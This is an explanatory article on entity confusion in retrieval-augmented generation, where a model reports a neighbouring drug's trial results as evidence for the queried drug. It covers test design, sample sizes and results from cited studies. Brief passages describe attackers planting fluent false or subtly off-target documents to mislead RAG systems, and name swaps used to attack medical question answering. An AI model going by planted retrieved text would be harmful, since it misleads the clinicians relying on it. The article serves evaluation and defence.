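# Adversarial retrieval that induces entity confusion in retrieval-augmented generation

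## What is entity confusion in retrieval-augmented generation?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question from documents that a search step has placed in its prompt. The documents supply facts the model never learned in training and let a reader check the answer against its sources. Entity confusion is an error in which the model presents evidence about one thing as evidence about another of the same kind.

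In an invented example, a doctor asks how well drug X, approved a few months ago, works in disease D. The search step returns five documents. Four report trials of drug Y, an older medicine for the same disease, and the fifth describes how X acts in the body but gives no results in patients. The model answers that 62% of patients with D respond to X, and it cites a real trial that reports this figure, but every patient in that trial took Y.

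X is the queried entity, the one the question is about, and Y is a neighbouring entity. The error has several names. *MES-RAG* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls it "Confusion Among Similar Entities", a term it uses for cases such as a customer asking about one product while the system fetches information about similar ones. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) uses its title as the name for the medical version. "Deceptive" describes the effect on readers and software and doesn't imply intent on the model's part. A program that only checks whether the claims in an answer come from the retrieved text will find the 62% there and pass the answer.

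It matters that X is new, because models often know from training what an established drug does, or can guess it from the name. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) tested models on recent drugs without retrieval. The models matched tividenofusp alfa to its disease about 83% of the time, but matched pivekimab sunirine, whose name gives no hint of its use, in only 1 of 12 trials. For a drug like pivekimab sunirine, a model has to rely almost entirely on the retrieved documents.

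### From question to cited answer

In *Beyond Similarity Search*, for example, Amin (2026) built a plain RAG system over the risk sections of American companies' annual reports. Before taking any questions, the system splits the documents into chunks of 1,400 characters, with 200 characters of overlap. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The reports, from 5,210 companies, produced 508,714 vectors.

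The same embedding model turns the question into a vector. The system then compares this vector with each chunk's vector by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It keeps the k chunks closest to the question, eight in Amin's case. This is called top-k selection.

Many systems then rerank the shortlist, using a second and usually slower model to reorder it. *HELEA* (2026), which matches records of the same entity across two knowledge graphs, picks candidates by cosine similarity, rescores them with a reranker, and selects matches by a weighted sum of the two scores. A reranker can only reorder what the search found, so if no trial of X in D reached the shortlist, reranking will not produce one.

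Finally, the system assembles the prompt from the instructions, the chunks and the question, and the model writes the answer. Amin's instructions told the model to answer only from the excerpts and to cite a filing number for every claim. Some systems add citations afterwards instead. BioGen, a biomedical challenge at the TREC retrieval conference, has a task for each arrangement (Sahoo, 2025). In one, the system writes an answer with citations in every sentence. In the other, it receives a finished sentence and has to find articles that support or contradict it.

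Wu and colleagues write the standard procedure in two lines. With q for the question, C for the collection of documents, R for the retriever and G for the model that generates the answer A (the letters are slightly changed here):

R(q, C) = {d₁, d₂, …, dₖ}

A = G(q, R(q, C))

Neither line has a separate term for the drug's name, which appears only as one of several words in q.

### Why the search returns the wrong drug

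Suppose an embedding had only five axes: disease D, trial vocabulary, name X, name Y, and another disease. The doctor's question might be (3, 2, 1, 0, 0), meaning it is mostly about disease D, partly about trials, and a little about name X. A report of a trial of Y in D would be (3, 2, 0, 1, 0), and a report of a trial of X in the other disease would be (0, 2, 1, 0, 3).

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their axis-by-axis products divided by the product of their lengths. All three vectors have length √14, so the divisor is 14. For the trial of Y, the products add up to 9 + 4 = 13, so the cosine is 13/14, about 0.93. For the trial of X in the other disease, they add up to 4 + 1 = 5, so the cosine is 5/14, about 0.36. The example also includes two more documents.

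| Document | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of X in D, if the collection has one | (3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| Trial of Y in D | (3, 2, 0, 1, 0) | 0.93 |
| How X acts in D, with no trial | (3, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.85 |
| Trial of X in another disease | (0, 2, 1, 0, 3) | 0.36 |

If the collection held a trial of X in D, that trial would rank first. But X is new, so the collection may not have one yet. Without it, four trials of Y rank first through fourth and the paper on how X works ranks fifth, as they did for the doctor's question.

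These numbers are made up, and real embeddings have hundreds of axes without such labels, but the example shows what the result depends on. If a drug's name has weight w instead of 1, the trial of Y in D scores 13/(13 + w²), and the trial of X in the other disease scores (4 + w²)/(13 + w²). The two tie at w = 3, when the name weighs as much as the disease. At any lower weight, the search ranks the trial of the wrong drug in the right disease higher.

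In practice, embeddings often give names too little weight. When Amin asked what manufacturing and supply-chain risks Moderna had disclosed, the top eight chunks all discussed supply-chain risk but came from Entegris, Hayward Holdings, Open Text, Arrowhead Pharmaceuticals and NVIDIA. The same question had worked when the collection held a single month of filings, so the failure came from the collection's growth. Amin cautions that the settings may have contributed, because the chunks were longer than the embedding model could take in and k, the number of chunks retrieved, stayed at eight.

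In *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*, Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026) measured how much closer an embedding model places a true match than a look-alike. They wrote 2,000 test sets, each containing a record of a business or person, a reworded version of that record, and a similar record of a different entity. BGE Base, a widely used embedding model, gave the true match a cosine similarity at least 0.10 higher than the look-alike's in about 61% of the sets, and at least 0.30 higher in only 15%. The records are synthetic and deliberately hard, so these results show how well the model separates look-alikes, not how common look-alikes are. Similar errors also occur in less contrived material. In *Dense X Retrieval* (2023), a question about Super Bowl 50 retrieves a passage about Super Bowl 5, and in *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025), a search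 for "purple flower" returns purple butterflies.

Keyword search tends to do better on names. Its standard method, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words extra weight, which amounts to raising w in the toy calculation. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong et al., 2021) tested questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" BM25 found a passage with the answer among its top 20 results for 72.0% of them, compared with 49.7% for DPR, an early embedding-based retriever. DPR handled famous entities but did much worse on rare ones, which is a problem if the entity is a drug released this spring. On the image captions of *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, all the newer embedding models beat BM25 overall, but on queries for a single entity, BM25 still beat one of the smaller models 40% of the time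 and lost 28% of the time.

*What is in a name?* (2025), by contrast, found that names can affect embeddings so much that two paragraphs with the same meaning get different vectors just because the people in them have different names. It recommends removing names before embedding, which may be sensible for comparing stories but would badly hurt retrieval for the doctor's question. How much a name counts evidently depends on the embedding model and the surrounding text, so the toy's w = 1 is one of many possible values.

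After a bad search, a RAG system can still avoid a bad answer by refusing to answer. Amin's system refused in 39 of 60 attempts, and Amin counted no false statements from it, though that count may be too low. In 12 attempts the system named the right company and the right sort of risk but cited no filing. Amin's scoring program looked only for names, keywords and filing numbers, so an answer that attributed another firm's risks to Moderna without a citation would have fallen into this group. The refusals still show that entity confusion occurs only when the search brings in the neighbour and the model uses the neighbour's evidence as if it belonged to X.

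### Errors that look similar

If the 62% figure appeared in none of the five documents, the error would be confabulation, a claim that no retrieved document supports. Caruzzo and colleagues count confabulation and entity confusion separately. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) makes much the same distinction. In one of its examples, a model says a patient has a history of Parkinson's disease, which appears nowhere in the context. In another, a model combines facts about two defendants who are both in the context.

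Some confabulation closely resembles entity confusion. *What's in a Name?* (2026) asked models about fictitious drugs, without retrieval. Two annotators reviewed 70 responses in which a model had taken the drug for a real one, and found information belonging to real drugs in 79% of them. The models commonly treated the fictitious drug's name as another name for a real drug. This is much like attributing one drug's results to another, but the information came from the model's memory rather than a retrieved document, so it counts as confabulation.

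A model can also repeat a false document. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) gives the example of a drug's recommended dose, on which the retrieved passages disagree. The guideline may have changed, or someone may have fabricated an update. Finding out which passage is true would resolve that case but not the doctor's, because all five of her documents are true.

Conflicts between memory and context occur when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), following an earlier survey, lists two more kinds of conflict, among the documents in the prompt and within the model's own memory. The confusion in the drug case can occur without any of these conflicts. The trials of Y can agree with one another, the paper on X contradicts none of them, and the model learned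 nothing about X in training that could contradict the prompt, so a system that checks for contradictions would find none.

A more similar error is mixing up two people who share a name. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models questions like "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" along with documents about several people of that name. They call an answer "merged" when it combines facts about different people without saying who is who. Amin saw something similar in a system that queried a database instead of searching text. All six false statements in the study came from treating people with the same surname as one person, including three people called Lozano. In such cases the question or the lookup key fits more than one entity, and a system can ask which one the user means or switch to an identifier. The doctor's question was not ambiguous in this way, because X and Y have different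 names and the doctor asked about X by name.

The opposite error is "attribution hallucination", where a model answers a question about a PDF correctly but points to the wrong place in it. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes a benchmark for this error. In the doctor's case, the figure appears where the model says it does, but the answer is wrong.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

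Researchers often call the conditions that bring out such errors adversarial, and they use the word for three rather different situations.

Most often a tester has constructed the conditions. The tester picks a retrieval condition (which entities the documents concern, how many documents there are, in what order they stand) because it is likely to cause trouble. The "peak adversarial conditions" of Caruzzo and colleagues are of this sort, and an error rate measured under them tells how badly a model can do when things are arranged against it. Nobody in this picture needs to be hostile. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, even speak of "adversarial facts", by which they mean facts that differ in content but have nearly the same embedding. Their pharmacological test material includes one entry on how strongly the cancer drug erlotinib inhibits the protein EGFR and another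 on how strongly it inhibits HER2. On a collection built to contain such look-alikes, embedding search put the right fact first only 20% of the time, no better than picking at random among the similar candidates. (Zahn and Chana are promoting a storage system of their own, which looks facts up by exact key.)

Equally hard conditions can arise without anyone planning them, especially when evidence on the queried entity is scarce or the system cannot find it. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of machine-written summaries of clinical trials, began by looking up drug names in an index of PubMed articles. The search returned two articles for trastuzumab and none for pembrolizumab or bevacizumab, although all three are among the best-known cancer drugs. The index stopped at December 2020 and had missed many of the brand and generic names that articles use. A system that finds nothing under the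 name has to fall back on similarity, which brings in drug Y. This can happen even when evidence is not scarce. Moderna's own risk section was in Amin's collection, but other companies' chunks crowded it out.

Finally, a real adversary may plant documents for the system to find. *EvoTrustRAG* assumes an attacker who inserts fluent false passages that are written to rank well and include dates and an invented update. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, point out that planted text can also be true but answer a slightly different question from the user's. They imagine a seller whose accurate product pages closely match what shoppers search for but fail one of their requirements. Zhang and colleagues put no such pages on the public web, and for web search they simulated planting by mixing their documents into the results. Their experiment therefore measures what a search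 agent does with a planted page once it is available, but doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get it there.

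## How is a retrieval condition built to provoke entity confusion?

A tester who wants to study entity confusion usually skips the search step and decides in advance what the model will read, so that a wrong answer has few possible causes. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose pairs of entities that a model could mix up, such as two drugs for the same disease.
2. Establish what is true of each. For drug X, this means finding out whether anyone has published a trial in disease D and, if so, what it found.
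3. Fix the documents and put them straight into the prompt.
4. Vary one property of the documents at a time, such as how many of them concern Y.
5. Add controls, meaning sets of documents that match the harmful set in everything but the property under test.
6. Score each answer as correct, confused, confabulated or abstaining.

With a live search, a wrong answer could come from either the search or the model's interpretation of the results. Amin's question about Moderna, for example, would have tested both how well the search worked as the collection grew and how well the model interpreted what it returned. Using fixed documents avoids this problem and lets other people repeat the test.

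Changing one thing at a time makes it possible to identify what caused an error. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), which deals with questions about images, added one distracting entity to an image and left the question and knowledge base unchanged. Retrieval got much worse, and the paper attributes the drop to the added entity. It also reports that an image's layout affects retrieval, so a control has to detect such side effects.

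Scoring is easier if every document reports a different number. Suppose a trial of X reports that 48% of patients respond, and four trials of Y report 57%, 62%, 66% and 71%. If a model answers 62% for X, it has almost certainly taken the figure from Y, whereas an answer of 53% is made up. An answer of 64% is harder to classify because it appears in no document, but it is the average of the four Y trials, so a careful scorer would count it as confusion too. An answer of "there is no trial of X here, though 62% responded to Y" is an abstention, even though it includes the 62% figure.

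### Choosing the pairs

Drug databases are an obvious source of pairs. *LABEL* (2026), a study of how well texts and language models cover the benefits and limits of drugs, uses the knowledge graphs PrimeKG and Hetionet, in which each edge records one fact about a drug and a disease. Any two drugs with a treatment edge to the same disease D are candidates for X and Y. The same graphs help establish what is true, but texts don't always use a disease's exact name. *LABEL* separates texts that give the exact name or an alternative from texts that give only a broader term, and from texts that give neither. A tester who searches only for the exact name of D could conclude that there is no evidence about X and D when there is plenty.

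A tester can also start from a search engine's mistakes. *REPAIR* (2026), which aims to improve scientific search, collects wrong documents that scored highly for a question, then looks for concepts that are common in them and rare in the right ones. This finds neighbours that a real retriever mixes up, though another retriever might mix up different ones.

Another way to provoke entity confusion is to add text with similar wording. *WinSyn* (2026), a test of question answering over workplace email, adds messages from other teams about projects with similar names, such as "Dashboard 2.0" and "Reporting Dashboard". *PrismRAG* (2025) uses a language model to create such text by rewriting a passage with different names, places or dates.

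Some of the groundwork came from a study that did not use retrieval. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) altered multiple-choice medical exam questions by replacing one wrong option with another. In one question, a woman who takes the antidepressant phenelzine gets a severe headache after a wine tasting, and the model has to choose which measurement is most likely to be high. The model correctly chose blood pressure, but it answered incorrectly when "parathyroid hormone" replaced "creatine phosphokinase" among the wrong options.

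The replacement names came from two lists: FDA-drugs, with over 2,300 names of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, and CTD-diseases, with over 9,800 disease names from a toxicology database. Drug names replaced drug names, and disease names replaced disease names. To choose among so many, Xian and colleagues sampled by distance from the right answer. If k is the right answer and eⱼ is a candidate name, the probability of picking eⱼ is

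pⱼ = h(k, eⱼ)ⁿ / Σᵢ h(k, eᵢ)ⁿ

Here h is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine between the two names' embeddings, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The exponent n sets the preference for near or far names. If one name is at distance 0.1 from the right answer and another is at 0.5, they are equally likely when n = 0. The near name is five times as likely when n = −1 and 3,125 times as likely when n = −5. When n is 1 or 5, the far name is more likely by the same ratios.

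On disease questions from the US medical licensing exam, a single random swap succeeded against Flan-T5-xxl, an 11-billion-parameter model, 12.2% of the time. Sampling near names raised this to 20.0%, while sampling far names gave 12.8%. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 8.6%, 11.5% and 8.8%. Near names usually succeeded more often than far names, but in some cases far names did better. On drug questions from the same exam, for example, far names succeeded against MedAlpaca-7B, a medical model, 9.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for near names. Xian and colleagues tuned n for the best results, so the gains over random swapping are probably somewhat overstated.

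Near and far names seemed to cause errors for different reasons. The harmful near names were varied, and Xian and colleagues think they worked because the model could not tell them from the right answer. A few far names, such as N-acetylglucosamine (an amino sugar) and technetium Tc 99m exametazime (a contrast agent), caused errors repeatedly, probably because they are obscure. A retrieval condition meant to provoke confusion with a particular entity should therefore sample names near it, because an obscure far name can cause errors unrelated to that confusion. But a name can also be too near. One successful swap offered "diabetes" as a wrong option when the right answer was type II diabetes, and it's debatable how wrong the model was to choose it.

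### Moving the swap into the documents

Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, applied substitution to retrieved documents. They first had a language model combine a question and its answer into a sentence, such as one stating that Wilhelm Röntgen received the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

In tests of conflicting evidence, the answer was replaced with a similar entity of the same type, and the model wrote a passage supporting the resulting false sentence. Replacements were limited to entities whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or lower with the original's, to avoid using another name for the same entity, which would create no conflict.

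To test distraction, Park and Lee also changed the other entities in the sentence. The sentence about Röntgen became "Jesse Douglas was the first recipient of the Fields Medal", and a language model expanded it into a paragraph. This is closer to the doctor's case, because a passage about the Fields Medal doesn't contradict anything about the Nobel Prize, just as a trial of Y doesn't contradict anything about X. Park and Lee discarded passages that contained the right answer, as well as new sentences whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.8 or higher. They then inserted one passage at a random position among the five documents the search had returned.

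Their controls are worth copying. They took only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original five documents, and measured how many it still answered correctly with a sixth. The sixth document was the distracting passage, a random passage retrieved for another question, or the next search result. For some questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, none of the five documents contained the answer, and Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, had correctly replied "unanswerable". Mistral kept that reply in only 49% of these cases when the distracting passage was added, and in 75% when a random passage was added. About half of the loss would therefore have happened with any extra document, but without the random control, all of it would have been attributed to distraction. GPT-4o-mini lost much less, about 15% with the distracting passage and 7% with the random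 one, but the random passage again accounts for nearly half of the loss.

These models are old, and their exact figures matter less than a weakness in the scoring. Park and Lee start from correct answers, so their measure can only go down. *MamaBench* (2026), which changes one detail in medical cases about mothers and children, counts changes in both directions. With plain retrieval, GPT-4o diagnosed 155 of 217 original cases correctly, then failed the altered version of 61 of them. It also got 36 altered cases right after failing the originals. GPT-4o lost 39% of its correct answers by Park and Lee's method, while its accuracy over all the cases fell from 71% to 60%. Testers should report both measures, because some answers flip on almost any change to the prompt.

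Park and Lee's scoring also doesn't separate entity confusion from confabulation. When the documents lacked the answer, Park and Lee counted any reply that was neither "unanswerable" nor correct as a hallucination. This came to 54% of GPT-4o-mini's replies on Natural Questions, but the figure doesn't show how many repeated a fact about a neighbouring entity.

### Keeping the model's memory out

A model that learned a fact in training can answer a question about it correctly without reading the retrieved document. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) get around this in the Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark (*PRGB Benchmark*) by changing the facts. They start from triples such as (2016 Olympics, host country, Brazil). A language model writes a document around each triple, with a placeholder where the value belongs. The testers then fill the placeholder with several values of the same kind and score the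 model being tested on each version. A model that relies on memory will give the same answer every time, and will be wrong whenever the document gives a different one.

Tan and colleagues used three values per question in their main experiments. For the Qwen2.5 models, around 30% of the results were mixed, with some versions right and others wrong. With only one value per question, each of these would have counted as a success or a failure, depending on the value.

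The benchmark sorts distracting documents by how closely their subject is related to the subject of the question. It groups 2,272 "child" entities under 224 "parents". For example, the 2016 and 2020 Games are both children of the Olympics. Documents about children of a different parent are weak noise, documents about siblings (the 2020 Games when the question is about 2016) are moderate noise, and documents about the parent in general are hard noise. The siblings correspond to drug Y. In an earlier version of the paper, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) required a sibling's document to state the same kind of fact the question asks for, but the formula in the published version allows any fact. The stricter rule is better for entity confusion, because a document that gives only the dose of Y can't supply a wrong response rate for X.

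One of the benchmark's error cases is a nearly pure example of entity confusion. The question is when Mozart performed the Turkish March. One document dates his performance to November 9, 1786, and another dates a performance by the singer Bobby McFerrin to October 7, 1783. GPT-4o answered with McFerrin's date. The dates are placeholders, and McFerrin was actually born in 1950.

To measure the effect of siblings, Tan and colleagues used five distracting documents each time and varied how many were about siblings. On the Chinese questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 95.3% when all five were unrelated and 84.5% when two were about siblings. The much larger Qwen2.5 MAX only fell from 95.9% to 94.2%. On the English questions, the 7B model fell from 89.0% to 83.7% with two documents about siblings, then recovered slightly to 85.1% with four.

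These questions always come with a document that contains the right answer, so they can't be used to test what a model does when it should abstain, as in the doctor's case. Tan and colleagues also object to the common practice of telling models to reply that the information is insufficient, because models that follow instructions well will then refuse more often. Abstention is hard to measure without some such instruction, but a tester can keep its wording the same in every condition.

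Another way to prevent the model from relying on memorized facts is to invent the drug. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) generated 500 artificial drug names and kept 243 after an automatic check and a web search, which removed names within a letter or two of a real drug. Even a name that passes such checks can lead a model to draw on what it knows about real drugs. *What's in a Name?* found that models treat "dimicillin", which has an invented stem and a real ending, as an antibiotic. They were more cautious about "dimiglimto", which has the same stem and an invented ending. A real ending may therefore lead the model to fill gaps in the documents with what it knows about the drug class, while the model may doubt that a fully invented name refers to a drug at all. Real new drugs often have class endings, so it seems best to use a name with a real ending and include a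 fully invented name as a control.

*What's in a Name?* goes further with real drugs, combining a real or invented stem with a real or invented ending to get four versions of each name. Comparing the four shows how much of a model's response comes from the ending alone. This is a small factorial design, a test that covers every combination of several properties, and the same approach works for documents.

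### A worked design for drug X

Caruzzo and colleagues also built their benchmark as a factorial design. The invented design below varies whether the doctor's documents include a trial of X in D, whether there are zero, two or four documents on Y, and whether the documents on Y report trial results. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, or cells. The third property doesn't apply when there are no documents on Y, so two cells are duplicates and ten remain.

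Every prompt contains six documents, so that length stays roughly constant. One is always the paper on how X acts in the body. Filler documents, which come from unrelated parts of medicine and contain no response rates, bring the total to six. The tester shuffles the documents for each question but keeps their relative order the same across cells, since position may matter too.

| Cell | Trial of X in D | Documents on Y | Results for Y | Filler | Right answer |
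|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | – | 4 | 48% |
| B | Yes | 2 | No | 2 | 48% |
| C | Yes | 2 | Yes | 2 | 48% |
| D | Yes | 4 | No | 0 | 48% |
| E | Yes | 4 | Yes | 0 | 48% |
| F | No | 0 | – | 5 | Abstain |
| G | No | 2 | No | 3 | Abstain |
| H | No | 2 | Yes | 3 | Abstain |
| I | No | 4 | No | 1 | Abstain |
| J | No | 4 | Yes | 1 | Abstain |

Cell J is the doctor's case with one filler document added. Its control cell depends on what the tester wants to know.

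| Question | Control for J | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Do trials of Y cause errors at all? | F | J has four trials of Y where F has filler |
| Do the results matter, or only the presence of Y? | I | The documents on Y report results only in J |
| Are four trials worse than two? | H | J has two more trials of Y and less filler |
| Does a trial of X protect the answer? | E | E has a trial of X where J has filler |

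Comparing J with I resembles an experiment by Caruzzo and colleagues, who removed the clinical evidence from their documents to find out what causes the error. If the results for Y raise the error rate more when X has no trial (J minus I) than when it has one (E minus D), the missing evidence on X makes the results for Y more likely to mislead the model.

None of the ten cells shows whether it matters that X and Y treat the same disease. The model might be just as likely to report a response rate for an asthma drug. To find out, the tester needs an eleventh cell with four trials of a drug for a different disease. *MUDDLE* (2026), which tests models on long documents, similarly separates distracting material on the same topic from random material. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) varies how much of the retrieved evidence is misleading,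 much as this design varies the number of documents on Y.

How many questions does each cell need? Suppose the tester wants to tell a confusion rate of 10% from one of 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With different questions in the two cells, the standard formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

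The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. So each cell needs about 200 questions, and ten cells need about 2,000 answers per model. Testing 13 models, as Caruzzo and colleagues did, would require 26,000 answers.

Estimates from fewer cases are much less certain. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), a study of whether models attach citations to answers after the fact, compares rates in a planted condition with rates in a control. The difference was 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 22.5) with 69 cases from one dataset, and 10.6 points (7.9 to 13.5) with 623 cases from another.

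Using the same questions in every cell usually makes the test more efficient, because what counts is then how many answers change. Let b be the share of questions on which the model is confused only in the harder cell, and c the share on which it is confused only in the easier one. The number of questions needed is approximately

n = (1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²))² / (b − c)²

If confusion rises from 10% to 20% and no question goes from confused to not confused, then b = 0.10 and c = 0, and 76 or 77 questions are enough. If 5% of questions go from confused to not confused, then b = 0.15 and c = 0.05, and the number needed roughly doubles to 155.

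All these numbers assume that the questions are independent. A tester with ten pairs of drugs could ask about each pair in 20 ways and get 200 questions, but a model that confuses a pair once tends to confuse it again. If answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 questions carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or 42, independent ones. Adding pairs is therefore better than adding ways to ask about each pair. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* similarly warns that only its dataset with 623 cases had enough separate groups of questions for a reliable interval.

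### When the test item is at fault

A large sample doesn't help if the documents have the wrong labels, and drugs make labelling difficult.

Most drugs have at least two names. A model that attributes trials of Zoloft to sertraline is right, because Zoloft is a brand of sertraline. Scoring also requires a list of brand names, because models sometimes use only the brand name. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, 20% of the 1,718 responses that mentioned lisdexamfetamine used only its brand name, Vyvanse, compared with under 1% for sertraline. For lisdexamfetamine, the share was 33% in responses to patients and 8% in responses to clinicians. Without a list of brand names, a scoring program would therefore make more mistakes for some drugs and some askers than for others.

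Park and Lee's cut-off of 0.8 is an easy way to exclude such aliases, but it can miss some, because two names for one drug may have quite different embeddings. It can also exclude two different drugs whose embeddings are very similar, and these are the most confusable pairs, which the tester wants to keep. A checked list of names is safer. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) uses two such lists: RABBITS, with 3,680 product names that experts have matched to codes in a standard drug classification, and a Canadian government list with 5,744. These lists also have gaps, especially for new drugs. In *Faithful by Design*, poor coverage of names hid articles on well-known cancer drugs, and it could also hide evidence on X from a tester.

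Combination treatments are harder to handle. Suppose a trial gave X and Y together to one group and Y alone to another, and 62% of the first group responded. The 62% is partly evidence about X, so a model that reports it as the effect of X has left out Y's role but hasn't simply taken a figure from the wrong drug. A trial of Y may also have used X as the comparison, in which case the document labelled "Y" contains the information about X that the doctor wants. The tester can exclude all such trials, but the test will then look less like the medical literature in diseases where combinations are normal. Otherwise, someone has to label each result by the treatment the patients received, which takes much longer than labelling each document by drug.

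Evidence about Y sometimes bears on X because the two belong to the same class and act in the same way. Tan and colleagues' benchmark handles this kind of inference in two ways. In one of its reasoning tasks, a document gives the cost of borrowing books at Ivy League universities, and the model should apply that general figure to a question about Harvard. In the filtering task, general information about the parent is the hardest kind of noise. Both choices are sensible because the filtering task also gives the model a document with the specific answer. For drugs, whether evidence carries over depends on the fact in question. A safety warning may apply to a whole class, but a response rate from one drug's trial usually won't apply to another drug. Questions about response rates are therefore safer test items than questions about side effects. Even then, the scorer should accept an answer that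 states that the trial was of Y and that X might do something similar.

Finally, a document the tester believes is irrelevant may contain the answer. Park and Lee treated a question as unanswerable if the exact answer string appeared in none of the five documents. GPT-4o-mini still answered 8% of these questions correctly on the TriviaQA dataset. It may have memorized the answers, or the documents may have worded them differently, and string matching can't distinguish the two cases.

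Even a few percent of bad labels can matter. *ConflictRAG* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into a set of 500 questions. People checked 100 of them and found that 91% had come out as intended. Suppose 9% of the items in cell J had the worst kind of fault, where the document labeled as being about Y actually answered the question about X. A model that used this document correctly would be marked as confused each time. If its true confusion rate on the sound items was 10%, the measured rate would be 0.91 × 10% + 9%, or about 18%. The tester collected 200 questions per cell to detect a difference only slightly larger than this 8-point error.

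*WinSyn* guards against this by checking that no correct answer changes when the distracting emails are added. It approves routine messages, such as out-of-office replies, automatically and has a language model compare the rest with the original answers. This is a little risky, since the model may mix up the same two projects. Tan and colleagues ran several strong models with the right documents and no noise, then manually checked and corrected the questions that more than one model had failed, around 30% of the dataset.

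In the drug design, the same check would mean running cell A first. This would reveal badly worded questions and errors in the trial of X, but not a mislabelled document on Y, because cell A has no documents on Y. To find mislabelled documents, someone who knows the drugs has to read the documents on Y, including some from questions where the model did well.

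## How often do models confuse entities in controlled tests, and why?

The most direct evidence comes from a benchmark by Caruzzo and colleagues. Under "peak adversarial conditions", the 13 models they tested confused entities at rates from 8% to 87%. The highest rate among the medical and biomedical models was 86.7%. By comparison, the same researchers measured a rate of 7.8% in a deployed system.

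The paper's abstract doesn't name the 13 models, list the benchmark's factors and their levels, or give the number of questions behind each rate, all of which affect how to interpret this range. If the 86.7% came from 30 answers, its 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 95%, compared with about 82% to 90% for 300 answers.

The abstract also gives no scoring rules, and the confusion rate depends heavily on which responses are included in the total. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about drug X. It abstains on 60, presents a result for drug Y as X's on 35, and makes up a figure on 5. Its confusion rate is 35% of all responses, but 88% of those that give a figure. Caruzzo and colleagues also built an automatic check for this error, but it is unclear from the abstract whether that check or human readers scored the benchmark.

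Chance also inflates a peak rate when a tester tries several retrieval conditions and reports the worst result. If the true confusion rate were 20% in each of ten conditions, with 50 answers per condition, the worst result would average about 29%. A tester can avoid this inflation by choosing the hardest condition in advance or by measuring the worst one again with new questions.

Still, these details are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 80 points between models. The 8% rate suggests that even documents chosen to mislead don't make the error inevitable. But a model that refused every question would score 0%, so judging the 8% model also requires its accuracy when the documents do contain a trial of X, as in cells A to E of the drug design.

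### Removing the results for Y

To find out what causes the error, Caruzzo and colleagues ran an ablation in which they removed the "entity-specific clinical evidence" from the retrieved documents. Entity confusion disappeared, and every remaining failure was a confabulation. The quoted phrase presumably refers to clinical results for Y, the neighbouring drug, because removing only X's results would leave Y's in place and would be unlikely to end the confusion.

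In the doctor's case, the ablation would delete the response rates from the four trials of Y. The model could then no longer attribute Y's 62% to X, so any response rate it gave for X would be made up.

Part of this result is true by definition, because a model can't present Y's results as X's if the documents contain no results for Y. But the models still made clinical claims when those results were absent, so some of their failures don't depend on having a wrong number to copy.

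The abstract describes what kind of failure remained, but doesn't give the total number of failures before and after. The invented numbers below show two outcomes that would fit that description.

| Documents | Abstains | Confuses X with Y | Confabulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With results for Y | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Without them, first possibility | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Without them, second possibility | 85% | 0% | 15% |

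If the model still fails 15% of the time without Y's results, those results cause most of its wrong answers, and filtering out documents on other drugs would prevent most errors. If it still fails 80% of the time, Y's results only determine which wrong answer it gives, so filtering would replace one kind of error with another. That would still help somewhat, because a faithfulness check can catch an invented number.

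Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of failure "respond to the same trigger". A plausible trigger is a question that asks for a clinical result when the documents contain none for X. The ablation is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it, because it removes Y's results without adding any for X. The direct test would be to add a trial of X, which is the comparison between cells J and E in the drug design. If both confusion and confabulation fell sharply, the missing evidence would be the likely trigger.

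### Evidence about treatments that cannot be real

Models also seem to rely on documents that should call for caution. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MedCounterFact, a dataset built from the MedEvidence benchmark. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEvidence, which is based on expert summaries of clinical trials. Each MedEvidence question comes with the relevant trials and asks whether an outcome, such as the risk of cholera, is higher, lower or the same with a treatment compared with a control.

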